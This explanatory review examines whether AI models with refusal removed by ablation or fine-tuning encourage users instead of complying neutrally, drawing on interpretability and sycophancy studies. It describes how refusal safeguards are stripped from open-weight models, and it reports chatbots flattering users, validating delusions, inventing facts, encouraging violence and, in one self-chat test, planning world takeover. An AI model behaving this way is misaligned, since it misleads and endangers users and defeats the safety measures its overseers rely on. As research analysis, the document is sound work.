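# Why AI models stripped of refusal can encourage users instead of complying neutrally

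## Refusal, neutral compliance and encouragement

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Companies that release such models as chat assistants train them further to follow instructions and to turn down some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, which is called refusal. Some companies publish their models' weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model processes text, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately. Many people have altered models to remove refusal. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security company, they published 3,471 original models of this kind between January 2024 and March 2026, and others made 8,164 compressed copies. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% of them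 on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

Some models stripped of refusal have a "bubbly persona" and call a plan to build a bomb a great idea, according to Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US government supports. He was interviewed for WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, and did not say how many models do this. The developer of a popular program for removing refusal, interviewed for the same report, compared AI to a search engine, and roughly holds that such a model is a neutral tool. Removing refusal would not obviously make a model enthusiastic, so Hunter's remark raises the question of why some would be.

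### Directions and steering

Much of the evidence on that question comes from studying what models compute internally. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word.

If the list held only two numbers, each activation would be a point on a map, with one number giving its east-west position and the other its north-south position. We could colour a point red if the model is flattering the user and blue if it is not. If the red points lie mostly north-east of the blue ones, an arrow from the middle of the blue cluster to the middle of the red cluster marks a line along which flattery varies, which researchers call a direction. Real activations hold thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

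A direction might accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it. To test this, researchers add the direction to the model's activations as it runs, or subtract it, and see how the output changes. This method, called steering, changes an activation *h* to *h* + *αw*, where *w* is the direction and *α* sets how much of it to add. If a positive *α* produces more flattery and a negative one produces less, the direction helps cause the flattery.

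Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used this method on a deliberately simple case in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. A user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for its view. The answer "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" combines two separable behaviours, praise and agreement with a falsehood. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer, so false agreement could not be put down to ignorance. They then compared the directions for praise, false agreement and correct agreement by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the main model they studied, the cosine between false and correct agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers but had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. Praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Steering along any one of the three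 directions strongly changed that behaviour and barely affected the other two, and smaller models from two families showed the same pattern. Arithmetic and simple facts are very different from a conversation about someone's life, but the separation also held in a test with untemplated conversations of several turns.

### The 2024 finding about refusal

The refusal direction separates a model's activations on requests it refuses from its activations on requests it answers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it in 13 chat models with published weights, from five families and with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In every model, they found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it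 made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a small Google model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Later work has found other directions that bear on refusal, but the 2024 result is still central to the subject.

The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, but what it represents is less certain. Arditi and colleagues allowed that it might stand for a concept such as "harm" or "danger", and one of their observations favours that reading. In four models that had not yet had chat training and did not refuse anything, they found that harmful requests already produced activations along the same direction. Chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. If so, erasing the signal could affect more than refusals.

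"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" does not settle whether removing refusal changes a model's tone. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and they used a second model to label each reply safe or unsafe. Neither measure records tone. They also compared an edited model of 8 billion parameters with the original on harmless requests. The answers were nearly indistinguishable, which they took as preliminary evidence that the edit leaves a model's chat personality alone. Scores on standard benchmarks also changed little, apart from a drop on a test of truthfulness. But the harmless requests they printed, such as one for five foods native to Mexico, give a model little to endorse. In another example, they asked both versions which of five requests they would accept. The original answered directly, while the edited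 model began with "What a delightful set of queries!" One reply doesn't establish a pattern, but a count of stock phrases would miss this kind of change.

### Three routes to a model that does not refuse

Refusal ablation, which hobbyists call abliteration, edits a model so that it can no longer use its refusal direction. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. WYSU cites research by NCITE that they now outnumber models altered in other ways.

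The older methods remove refusal through training. A developer can train a model on ordinary conversations after deleting every example in which the assistant refuses, so the model has no refusals to imitate. Or the developer can train it on conversations in which the assistant fully answers harmful requests, which teaches compliance directly. 10a Labs found models altered in all these ways in circulation, along with 547 blends of altered models with other models, which inherit the removal of refusal without anyone repeating the process. A model meant to comply with every request, however harmful, is called a helpful-only model, regardless of how it was made.

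A model trained on written answers can learn their tone as well as their willingness to comply, so a training set full of cheerful replies may produce a cheerful model. Ablation supplies no answers to imitate, so if an ablated model replies with gushing enthusiasm, either the original model already replied that way or the edit affected something besides refusal.

All three routes change the model's weights. Sokhansanj therefore distinguishes them from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an unaltered model into complying. The distinction is also useful here because many jailbreaks assign the model a role, which may explain the tone of its answers, while an altered model can comply without one.

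### One request, four responses

Suppose a user says they are putting all their savings, $40,000, into one cryptocurrency and asks for help. A model could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What the model might write | Helps with the purchase? | Judgement on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help you put all your savings into a single cryptocurrency." | No | Against, at least by implication |
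| Compliance with a warning | "You could lose most of this money, and I would keep several months' expenses out of it. If you go ahead, open an account with a regulated exchange, verify your identity, transfer the money and place the order." | Yes | Against |
| Neutral compliance | "Open an account with a regulated exchange, verify your identity, transfer the money and place the order. Fees vary, so compare them first." | Yes | None |
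| Encouragement | "Bold move, and a smart one! Most people never find the nerve. Open an account today, before the price runs away from you." | Yes | In favour |

Neutral compliance means doing what the user asked without praising the plan, endorsing it or urging the user to carry it out. Encouragement goes beyond the request by endorsing the plan or urging the user on. The user in the example wanted help with a purchase and did not ask whether the plan was smart.

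A model can respond to a request by refusing, warning the user, complying neutrally or encouraging the user. Successfully removing refusal eliminates the first kind of reply but does not determine how replies divide among the other three. Two models that never refuse would get the same perfect score on a test for refusals, even if one warned nine users in ten and the other encouraged nine in ten.

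The savings plan shows this more clearly than a request about a bomb would. The plan is legal and the money is the user's own, so a chat model with its safety training intact would probably warn the user and then help. Its *r* was close to zero from the start. On the simplest view of refusal, removing it should therefore change nothing in this conversation. If the altered model drops the warning and starts encouraging the user, the alteration has changed more than refusal.

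Models that can still refuse can also encourage users. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Beth LaMontagne, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, recalls that the updated model told users who asked about a risky business idea that they were right. An encouraging reply from an altered model is therefore weak evidence of what the alteration did, unless someone has also tried the same request on the original model.

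The line between neutral compliance and encouragement is also less clear than it looks in the table. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared advice from eight models with advice from people, and one of the faults they scored was accepting the user's framing without challenging a questionable premise. In their example, a longboarder who has had bad falls and a near miss with a car asks how to become more fearless, and a reply that simply offers tips for doing so counts as a fault. The neutral reply about the savings would count as one too, because it never questions the plan. The models accepted the framing in 90% of cases and the human advisers in 60%, so much of what is measured here is how people ordinarily answer questions. Failing to question a bad plan can certainly do harm, but it is a different behaviour from praising the plan, and a study that counts both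 under one heading cannot show whether a model has moved from one to the other.

### Kinds of sycophancy

Most research relevant to encouragement is described as research on sycophancy, which means favouring the user's approval over independent judgement. The two overlap, but a model can be sycophantic when there is no plan to encourage, for example by agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5. It could also encourage a reckless plan without flattering anyone.

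Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with factual or logical errors, while only 12 dealt with open praise and 11 with open endorsement of the user's emotions. Results depend on which behaviour is tested. One established test ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while the test by Cheng and colleagues ranks it as the least. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a serious problem and 88.7% that training on human preferences is its main cause, but they differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophancy. On a scale from −3 to +3, unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference that shows only in tone or in softened criticism scored close to neutral.

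Three kinds of encouragement need separate names because the evidence presented later differs for each. False agreement means agreeing with a claim that is wrong or unsupported by the evidence. For example, the user with the savings might add that the coin cannot lose value, and the model might agree.

Excessive praise is a more favourable judgement of the user or their work than the facts support, such as telling the same user that they have a sharper eye than most fund managers. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured it by comparing the praise in a reply with the amount justified by the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. For example, some praise is justified when a five-year-old gets a sum right, but not when an engineer does. The researchers found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4,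 and about 30% from two Chinese models with published weights. Rates varied widely by subject, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraising in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but 1.3% of replies to economics questions. Personal plans resemble the moral cases more than the economics questions, so a test made of exam questions will probably understate how often models overpraise such plans.

Emotional validation acknowledges or affirms what the user feels, as in "It makes sense that you're worried about being left behind." It isn't necessarily sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) describe a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it in front of friends. A good reply sympathizes with the user about the humiliation while maintaining that the earth is not flat. They score warmth and yielding separately because a test that counts all sympathy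 as yielding will reward cold models.

Enthusiasm can occur in more than one of these kinds of response. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbots' conduct. The ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. People tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of obsequious ones. The "bubbly persona" that Hunter described could be excitement, flattery, endorsement of the plan, or some mixture, and only endorsement is encouragement in the sense used here.

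### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why a model without refusal might encourage its users. Removing refusal may also remove caution and doubt, because whatever the alteration disables was doing more than triggering refusals. Training on human approval may have made the model inclined to please users from the start, and refusal prevented it from encouraging dangerous or foolish plans. A model that no longer refuses may also take on a different character, one that is enthusiastic as well as willing to agree to everything. Or there may be little to explain, because ordinary models already encourage people a good deal and people notice it more when the plan is to build a bomb.

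## What has been observed, and the case that there is little to explain

The first three explanations matter only if models without refusal encourage users more than the original models would have. This is hard to judge from the published evidence, because most of it measures how often models comply. Reports of enthusiasm are rarer and rest mainly on impressions.

### Counts of compliance

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories (pages for downloading models) under 1,303 accounts. The study's preprint gives slightly lower compliance rates than those quoted earlier, averaging 74.1% for the altered models and 18.8% for the five unaltered ones.

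A separate language model graded each reply on a scale from nonsense and flat refusal, through vague answers, to full and detailed compliance. A dry list of steps and a gushing one would get the same grade. The study also mostly compares group averages rather than each altered model with its original. The altered group mixes ablated models, models with further training and blends of several models, so the averages don't isolate the effect of any one method.

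*Guardrails Under Test* describes a narrower test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models had no safety training left; one complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them. The graders recorded whether a model complied and how much its answer added to what a web search would find. They also recorded replies that opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway, which made up 15% of all replies. That category comes close to "compliance with a warning", but it does not capture praise or urging. The article warns that a model could encourage an attacker over a long exchange, but the benchmark could not have detected this because every test consisted of one question and one answer.

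In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, a report from the security company Alice, Orr (2026) writes that six ablated models "enthusiastically replied" to 96–100% of harmful requests. But the reported figures measure only compliance, and Orr describes such models as equally enthusiastic about proofreading emails.

### Impressions and scores of tone

Hunter's remark about a "bubbly persona" concerns tone, and he has seen these models at work. He took part in an April 2026 workshop where lawmakers watched uncensored models produce attack guidance (NCITE, 2026). Hunter and Hughes (2026) write in *The AI Threat We're Not Talking About* that altered models "enthusiastically answer even the most malicious requests". That statement describes the models' behavior without measuring how often it occurs, and it isn't independent of the "bubbly persona" remark because Hunter is behind both.

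The French journalist Golberg (2026) came away with a different impression after putting dangerous requests to an "uncensored" model running on a local computer. In *Test d'une IA non censurée*, he called the model docile and wrote that it cooperated with aplomb, which sounds closer to neutral compliance than to encouragement. Neither his test of one model nor Hunter's remark can settle much.

Some researchers have scored tone systematically, mostly in ordinary products. In *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, examined how chatbots respond to users drawn to extremist ideas. According to *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, which appears to describe the same study, the researchers sorted replies by stance. The safest replies challenged the user's assumptions or directed them to help. Some rebutted or deflected,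 some validated the user's framing uncritically, and the worst actively encouraged the user or escalated.

This scale suits the question because it separates accepting a user's framing from urging the user on. ISD found that about one in 30 replies from mainstream systems was high-risk, and that fringe systems did worse. But the two groups differ in many ways besides refusal. Among the mainstream systems, companion chatbots, which companies market as offering human-like relationships, were more likely than general-purpose ones to validate users uncritically. ISD suggests that an emphasis on building rapport may be responsible, which would mean that encouragement results partly from product design.

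The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN also distinguished help from encouragement when their researchers posed as users planning violent attacks and tested ten ordinary chatbots. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases. No other chatbot explicitly encouraged violence in this way, according to a passage copied into the blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, so a chatbot can evidently help nearly every time without encouraging the user.

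### An original model and its edited copy

One experimenter compared Google's Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, with a refusal-ablated version that someone else had already published. In each trial, two instances of the same version talked to each other for up to 50 turns, both with the same brief instruction to be a helpful assistant. The first instance received an opening message, and its reply was the first message the second instance received. The experimenter ended the conversation if it produced six identical messages in a row.

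One opening gave the model complete freedom to pursue whatever it wanted. Both the original and the ablated version tended to end in a loop of blissful farewells. The experimenter then trained classifiers, which are simple statistical programs, to identify which version had produced a transcript. A classifier using only message lengths and early endings was right 55.4% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. One using the frequencies of words and word pairs was right 80.4% of the time, and one using numerical summaries of meaning was right 81.4% of the time.

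The two versions therefore differed in wording even when the conversation gave them little to refuse. The ablated version was not obviously more enthusiastic. On this opening, the terms most typical of the original included "fascinating" and "fascinating proposition", the phrase that sounds most like praise, while "unified" and "silicon" were typical of the ablated version.

The experimenter tried seven openings, from a neutral control to an explicit invitation to scheme, deceive or harm. The two versions became easier for the classifiers to tell apart as the openings became more harmful. In response to the explicit invitation, the original model soon raised safety concerns, while the ablated version went straight into plans for taking over the world. Most messages that a separate safety classifier flagged came from conversations with that opening.

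This divergence is what one would expect if ablation had removed only the model's objections. The ablated version supplied the schemes that the opening invited. No user was present whose plan the model could praise, and nobody scored the transcripts for praise or endorsement. The experimenter had the impression that the ablated version's persona was similar to the original's, but acknowledged that the edit might have changed the model in ways unrelated to refusal.

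### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept that altered models sometimes encourage users effusively, but argue that the original models would have done the same if they had answered.

Ordinary chat models praise people a great deal. In the study of excessive praise described earlier, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise for insight was the most common kind, appearing in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, depending on the model. Models often described ordinary contributions as unusually insightful, and excessive praise became more common when users asked for an evaluation. Calling a bomb plan a great idea could be the same habit applied to a different subject. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, an unaltered model, DeepSeek, ended an exchange about choosing long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" That sign-off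 would suit a conversation with a hunter, and is alarming only because of what the user had said before.

Unaltered models also validate beliefs that they should question. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated conversations of 16 turns between six models and users in growing distress. They ran each conversation in two versions, one of which gave the user a delusional belief, for example that an AI was god-like. With the delusion present, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each confirmed it in fewer than 5% of turns. The largest Llama model did so in 41% of turns, and three smaller models with published weights in 53–61%. Nobody had removed refusal from any of these models. Llama and Qwen, which supplied three of the four weaker models, are also the families with the most altered versions in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. An altered Llama that validates a delusion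 may be behaving much as the original did. (Delusion validation by helpful-only models is a closer test, and it bears on whether the method of removing refusal matters.)

Refusal would hide this habit on dangerous subjects, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference that could make. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of requests and encourages the user in a share *e* of the requests it answers. Encouraging replies then make up this share of all replies:

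(1 − *r*) × *e*

Let *e* be 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If compliance rises from 18.8% to 74.1%, as in the preprint's averages, encouraging replies rise from 5.6% of the total to 22.2%. That is about four times as much encouragement, although the model is no more likely to encourage a user when it complies. The additional replies would also concern dangerous requests, where people are most likely to notice and remember a cheerful tone.

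Scoring methods can also make neutral compliance look like encouragement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), in its classification of sycophancy, says a model can endorse a user's position by leaving out relevant concerns because raising them would be uncomfortable. A rater cannot see a model's reasons in a transcript, so they could easily count neutral compliance as endorsement. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of models in mental-health conversations, reproduces a clinical scale that gives the lowest mark both to replies that encourage suicide and to replies that provide details of methods. Clinicians have good reason to treat both as dangerous, but a model could get the lowest mark without any encouraging tone.

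Pass/fail scoring can also miss encouragement in the original models when it accompanies a refusal, which would make it look new in the altered ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, a user wanted to claim 90% of their house as a home office and asked the model to validate their protest. The model said it could "absolutely validate the spirit" of the protest, then declined to support the claim. A human rater gave the reply five out of five for sycophancy, but the automatic verdict was that the model had challenged the user. About 94% of mildly to moderately sycophantic replies passed in the same way.

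The edit itself may also damage the model. Sokhansanj found a small increase in errors among altered models and thought the alteration had probably made them unstable. Faults can also come from the files that accompany a model. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, discarded one model's entire run because an outdated template had garbled its instructions. An observer who knows only that a model is "uncensored" might mistake such faults for a new personality.

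However, ablation can affect more than refusal, in ways that general damage does not fully explain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect when the direction for a concept had been added to their activations. Ablating the refusal direction improved detection, net of false alarms, in all five models, and the largest improvement in each ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points. Ablating a random direction of the same size mostly did not improve detection. The experiment did not measure tone, but the same random-direction control would work for encouragement.

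### Evidence that would refute it

If removing refusal only reveals cheerfulness that was already there, *e* should stay the same on requests that the original model never refused. Researchers would need to test this on such requests, like the one about the savings, because when the original model refuses, it gives no answer whose tone they can compare.

A good test would give such requests, with the same settings and instructions, to three versions of a model: the original, an ablated copy and a copy with a random edit of the same size. Raters who did not know which version they were reading would score encouragement separately from help and from missing warnings. If the ablated copy encouraged users more often than both others, and the result held across several model families, the sceptic would be wrong. Otherwise, Hunter's "bubbly persona" would probably be the original model's manner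 on a subject it used to avoid.

None of the reports above meets this standard. The compliance counts don't measure tone, and the studies that scored tone didn't compare a model with its ablated copy. The self-chat experiment comes closest. Its results mostly support the sceptic, because the two versions' conversations ended similarly after a benign opening and diverged more when the opening invited harm. But classifiers could distinguish the versions even after the benign opening, and without a randomly edited copy for comparison, we can't tell whether removing refusal caused that difference or whether any edit would have.

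The test of ten chatbots is harder for the sceptic to explain. Perplexity assisted the supposed attackers every time, so it should have encouraged some of them if a cheerful manner were enough to produce encouragement whenever a model answers. The sceptic could reply that Perplexity still had its safety training, which may restrain approval of violence even when it fails to prevent help. But in that case safety training does more than produce refusals, and removing it could do more than uncover an existing tone. Fafuła challenges the sceptic more directly, having found that ablated models became more optimistic about share prices in a task that gave them nothing to refuse. However, expecting a share to rise is different from praising the person who buys it.

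## First explanation: removing refusal also removes caution and doubt

When a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, something in its activations must mark the request as dangerous, just as something must mark a plan as risky when the model warns a user against putting $40,000 into one cryptocurrency. The first explanation is that these two signals overlap, so an edit that deletes the danger signal to stop refusals would also weaken warnings, and perhaps other kinds of hesitation, such as "I'm not sure" or "this may not work". This fits a suggestion by Arditi and colleagues that the refusal direction might really represent harm or danger.

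However, losing caution would not be enough to make a model encouraging. A model that only stopped warning people would comply neutrally, explaining how to buy the cryptocurrency without commenting on the decision. To explain a reply like "Bold move, and a smart one!", we also have to assume that caution normally suppresses the model's eagerness to please. We can state this assumption exactly in terms of directions.

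### How an overlap would work

Let *h* be an activation, *r* the refusal direction and *s* a direction for sycophancy, with *r* and *s* both of length 1. (In the previous section, *r* stood for a refusal rate.) To find how far *h* lies along *s*, we multiply each number in *h* by the matching number in *s* and add up the results. The total, written *s·h*, is the sycophancy reading. The refusal reading, *r·h*, works the same way. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the refusal direction:

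*h′* = *h* − (*r·h*)*r*

Taking the sycophancy reading of both sides gives:

*s·h′* = *s·h* − (*r·h*)(*s·r*)

The last term, *s·r*, is the cosine between the two directions. It is negative if they are partly opposed, so that more refusal goes with less sycophancy. The table gives a worked example with invented numbers.

| Case | *s·h* before | *r·h* | *s·r* | *s·h′* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong refusal reading, opposed directions | 1 | 5 | −0.3 | 2.5 |
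| Weak refusal reading, opposed directions | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.15 |
| No refusal reading, opposed directions | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Strong refusal reading, unrelated directions | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong refusal reading, partly aligned directions | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The two-number map used earlier illustrates the first row. Suppose the refusal direction points due east, and the sycophancy direction points mostly north but slightly west. An activation 5 steps east and about 2.6 steps north has a sycophancy reading of 1, because its eastward position lowers the reading. Ablation moves the point to 0 steps east without changing its northward position. This raises the reading to 2.5 without adding any sycophancy.

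The other rows show how easily the effect could fail to appear. If the two directions are unrelated, ablation leaves the sycophancy reading unchanged, and if they are partly aligned, ablation makes the model less sycophantic. Even if they are opposed, ablation changes nothing unless the prompt produces some refusal reading. The explanation therefore requires some refusal activity on prompts that the model would never have refused. Arditi and colleagues found that harmless prompts produced a low reading, which would explain why their edited model answered them almost exactly as the original did. A low reading isn't necessarily zero, though, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that setting the reading to zero may not leave the model in a meaningful state.

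The model would not refuse a request about risky savings, but the risk might still produce a moderate refusal reading, between those for a request to list Mexican foods and a request about a bomb. If so, the overlap explanation predicts that an ablated model will encourage the user more than the original does, while the sceptic of the previous section predicts no change.

The formula describes only one activation. Later layers compute new activations from the altered one and could magnify or cancel the change. The increase in the sycophancy reading might also be too small to change the model's words. So the arithmetic shows only that an overlap could produce encouragement, and support for the explanation has to come from how ablated models behave.

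### A task with nothing to refuse

Fafuła, an independent researcher who runs a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, tested ablated models in July 2026 on a task unrelated to refusal. In the simulation, AI agents write briefs on each company and debate its prospects, and a model playing the research director then predicts whether the share price will rise or fall. Fafuła saved the briefs and debates and gave the same text to four models: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and an ablated copy of each. Both copies came from the same publisher.

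Each model made five separate decisions a week about each of 60 companies for 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. For every decision, the model also stated its confidence from 0 to 1, chose a horizon of one, two or four weeks, and wrote a sentence criticizing its own choice. Weekly share price movements are nearly random, so a consistent gap between an original model and its copy would reflect an inclination rather than skill.

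The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing once, so no refusals were hiding how they would have answered.

| Measure | Gemma, after ablation | Qwen, after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions predicting a rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
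| Length of self-criticism | up 4.0 words | up 7.4 words |
| Average stated confidence | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |

The rise in optimism is the best-supported of these results. Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data, and the 95% confidence intervals are well above zero, at 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The market's rise of about 15% over the period can't explain a gap between two models given the same text. The gap also persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

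The evidence on doubt is less clear. Both ablated models used fewer words for risk, doubt and uncertainty, as the first explanation predicts. But they also made more concessions, and if "although" and "despite" count as hedging, the ablated Gemma hedged slightly more than the original. Fafuła had promised to finalize the list of doubt words before the experiment but did so only afterwards, and therefore treats this result as exploratory.

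Stated confidence fits the explanation even less well. If ablation simply removed doubt, both models should have reported higher confidence. Qwen did, but Gemma reported slightly lower confidence, and the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%. Yet the ablated Gemma's decisions were no less consistent. When asked the same question repeatedly, all four models gave the same prediction more than 90% of the time. The doubt a model states therefore seems to reveal little about how consistently it will decide.

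An overlap could explain this result if the refusal direction pointed partly towards confidence in one model family and partly away from it in the other. Fafuła suggests measuring the angle between the refusal and confidence directions in each model and checking whether it predicts how confidence changes, but has not done so. Until someone does, the overlap explanation fits a rise, a fall or no change in confidence equally well, so the confidence results can't support it.

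### Errors that looked like lost doubt

An earlier pilot of the stock experiment seemed to support the first explanation much more strongly, but the effect on Gemma's stated confidence reversed when Fafuła repeated the work with uncompressed models. In the pilot, the ablated model expressed less doubt and made no low-confidence decisions. However, the original and ablated models had been compressed with different software, which can change a model's behaviour by itself.

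The outdated template mentioned earlier spoiled part of the repeat. A template puts instructions into the format a model expects, but the one supplied with the ablated Gemma added stray brackets and line-break codes to the prompt. Fafuła found the problem by checking the exact text each model had received, then discarded all 5,400 of the ablated Gemma's decisions and collected them again. The table uses the new decisions.

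General damage to the models does not seem to explain the remaining differences. Every reply followed the required format, and the ablated Qwen did as well as the original on every instruction-following check. The ablated Gemma was somewhat vaguer about what would change its answer, naming a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the original. However, Fafuła did not include a randomly edited copy for comparison.

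Fafuła notes that the optimism could also be part of a more general shift towards positivity or agreeableness, and that only tests outside finance could settle whether it is. If the shift is general, the experiment is directly relevant to encouragement. But the task didn't include a user whose hopes the model could endorse. A simple variation would be to tell the model that the user has bet on the price falling. An agreeable model should then predict a fall more often, while one that is only optimistic should keep predicting a rise.

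### Small drops in truthfulness

The other main evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as the belief that swallowed chewing gum takes seven years to digest. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation lowered all 13 models' scores on this test by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. On the other benchmarks, the average loss was under one point, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

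"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" suggests that a model without refusal might naturally answer TruthfulQA differently, because the benchmark covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, replied that the government does not lie about this and that no conclusive evidence links UFOs to aliens. The ablated copy began "The eternal question!", conceded that there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth.

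The ablated reply is close to the behaviour in question, because it is livelier than the original and goes along with a false premise instead of correcting it. But when the researchers asked a larger ablated Llama in the same study for irrefutable evidence that the earth is flat, it replied that it was happy to help and then said that no such evidence exists. Removing refusal had not stopped that model from contradicting a user, at least on that question.

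A drop of a few points on a multiple-choice test is also hard to interpret. The model may have lost some knowledge, or it may have kept the knowledge but become more likely to choose a familiar falsehood. Only the second resembles a loss of caution.

### Knowing the truth and stating a falsehood

A study submitted to an online forum in 2026 tried to distinguish between these possibilities. It used a version of TruthfulQA that pairs one true answer with one false one, because some of the original multiple-choice questions could be answered without reading them, by eliminating similar options. The study then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. If ablation had destroyed knowledge, the probe should have become less accurate.

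In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy hardly changed, going from 87.3% before ablation to 86.7% afterwards. But the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. A Llama model showed the same pattern, while neither Yi nor Gemma showed a significant drop. Differences in the length or familiarity of the answers did not account for the drops in Qwen and Llama.

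The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers. Two language models judged the replies without being told which version had produced them, and a reply counted as containing a falsehood only if both judges found one.

| Model | Answers containing a falsehood, original | Answers containing a falsehood, ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma | 31.5% | 30.8% |

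In Qwen, 115 of the 790 answers changed from truthful to false, and only 20 changed from false to truthful. Much of the increase in false answers came from invented details in otherwise correct answers. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen answered that it has no recorded composer, while the ablated copy confidently named one.

This study deserves less weight than the others. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text that language models have written or edited. The rejection gives no reason to think the data are wrong, but it gave the forum's readers less chance to find mistakes. The author also ablated each model only once, and the judges agreed only moderately well with human ratings. Still, the author wrote down the predictions and analysis plan before generating any answers, and the difference in Qwen is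 far too large to be chance.

If the result holds, it is better evidence of lost doubt than the stock experiment is, because admitting that nobody knows who wrote a tune takes a kind of restraint, and the ablated Qwen showed less of it. Deleting what different kinds of refusal have in common could plausibly make a model less likely to admit ignorance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a cosine of about 0.70 to 0.79 between the direction for refusing unsafe requests and the direction for declining to answer because the model doesn't know. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a large component common to different kinds of refusal. But the cosine was about 0.71 in an unmodified Gemma and 0.79 in Qwen, too small a difference to easily explain why falsehoods rose so much in one family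 and not at all in the other.

Stating a falsehood is also different from agreeing with a user. Nobody had told Qwen that the tune had a known composer, so it wasn't agreeing with anyone when it invented one. The author tested whether sycophancy explained the change, but the original model already scored at the top of the scale, so the test could not show an increase.

Removing restraint can even make an answer more faithful to the facts. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examined models that summarise and translate criminal judgments, a job that requires them to describe violent and sexual offences plainly. Ablation lowered translation quality by less than 0.1 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers checked the summaries by hand, they found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence and that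 the ablated model kept them. This is weak evidence because they did not measure how often it happened, but it suggests that caution can conflict with truthfulness on some tasks.

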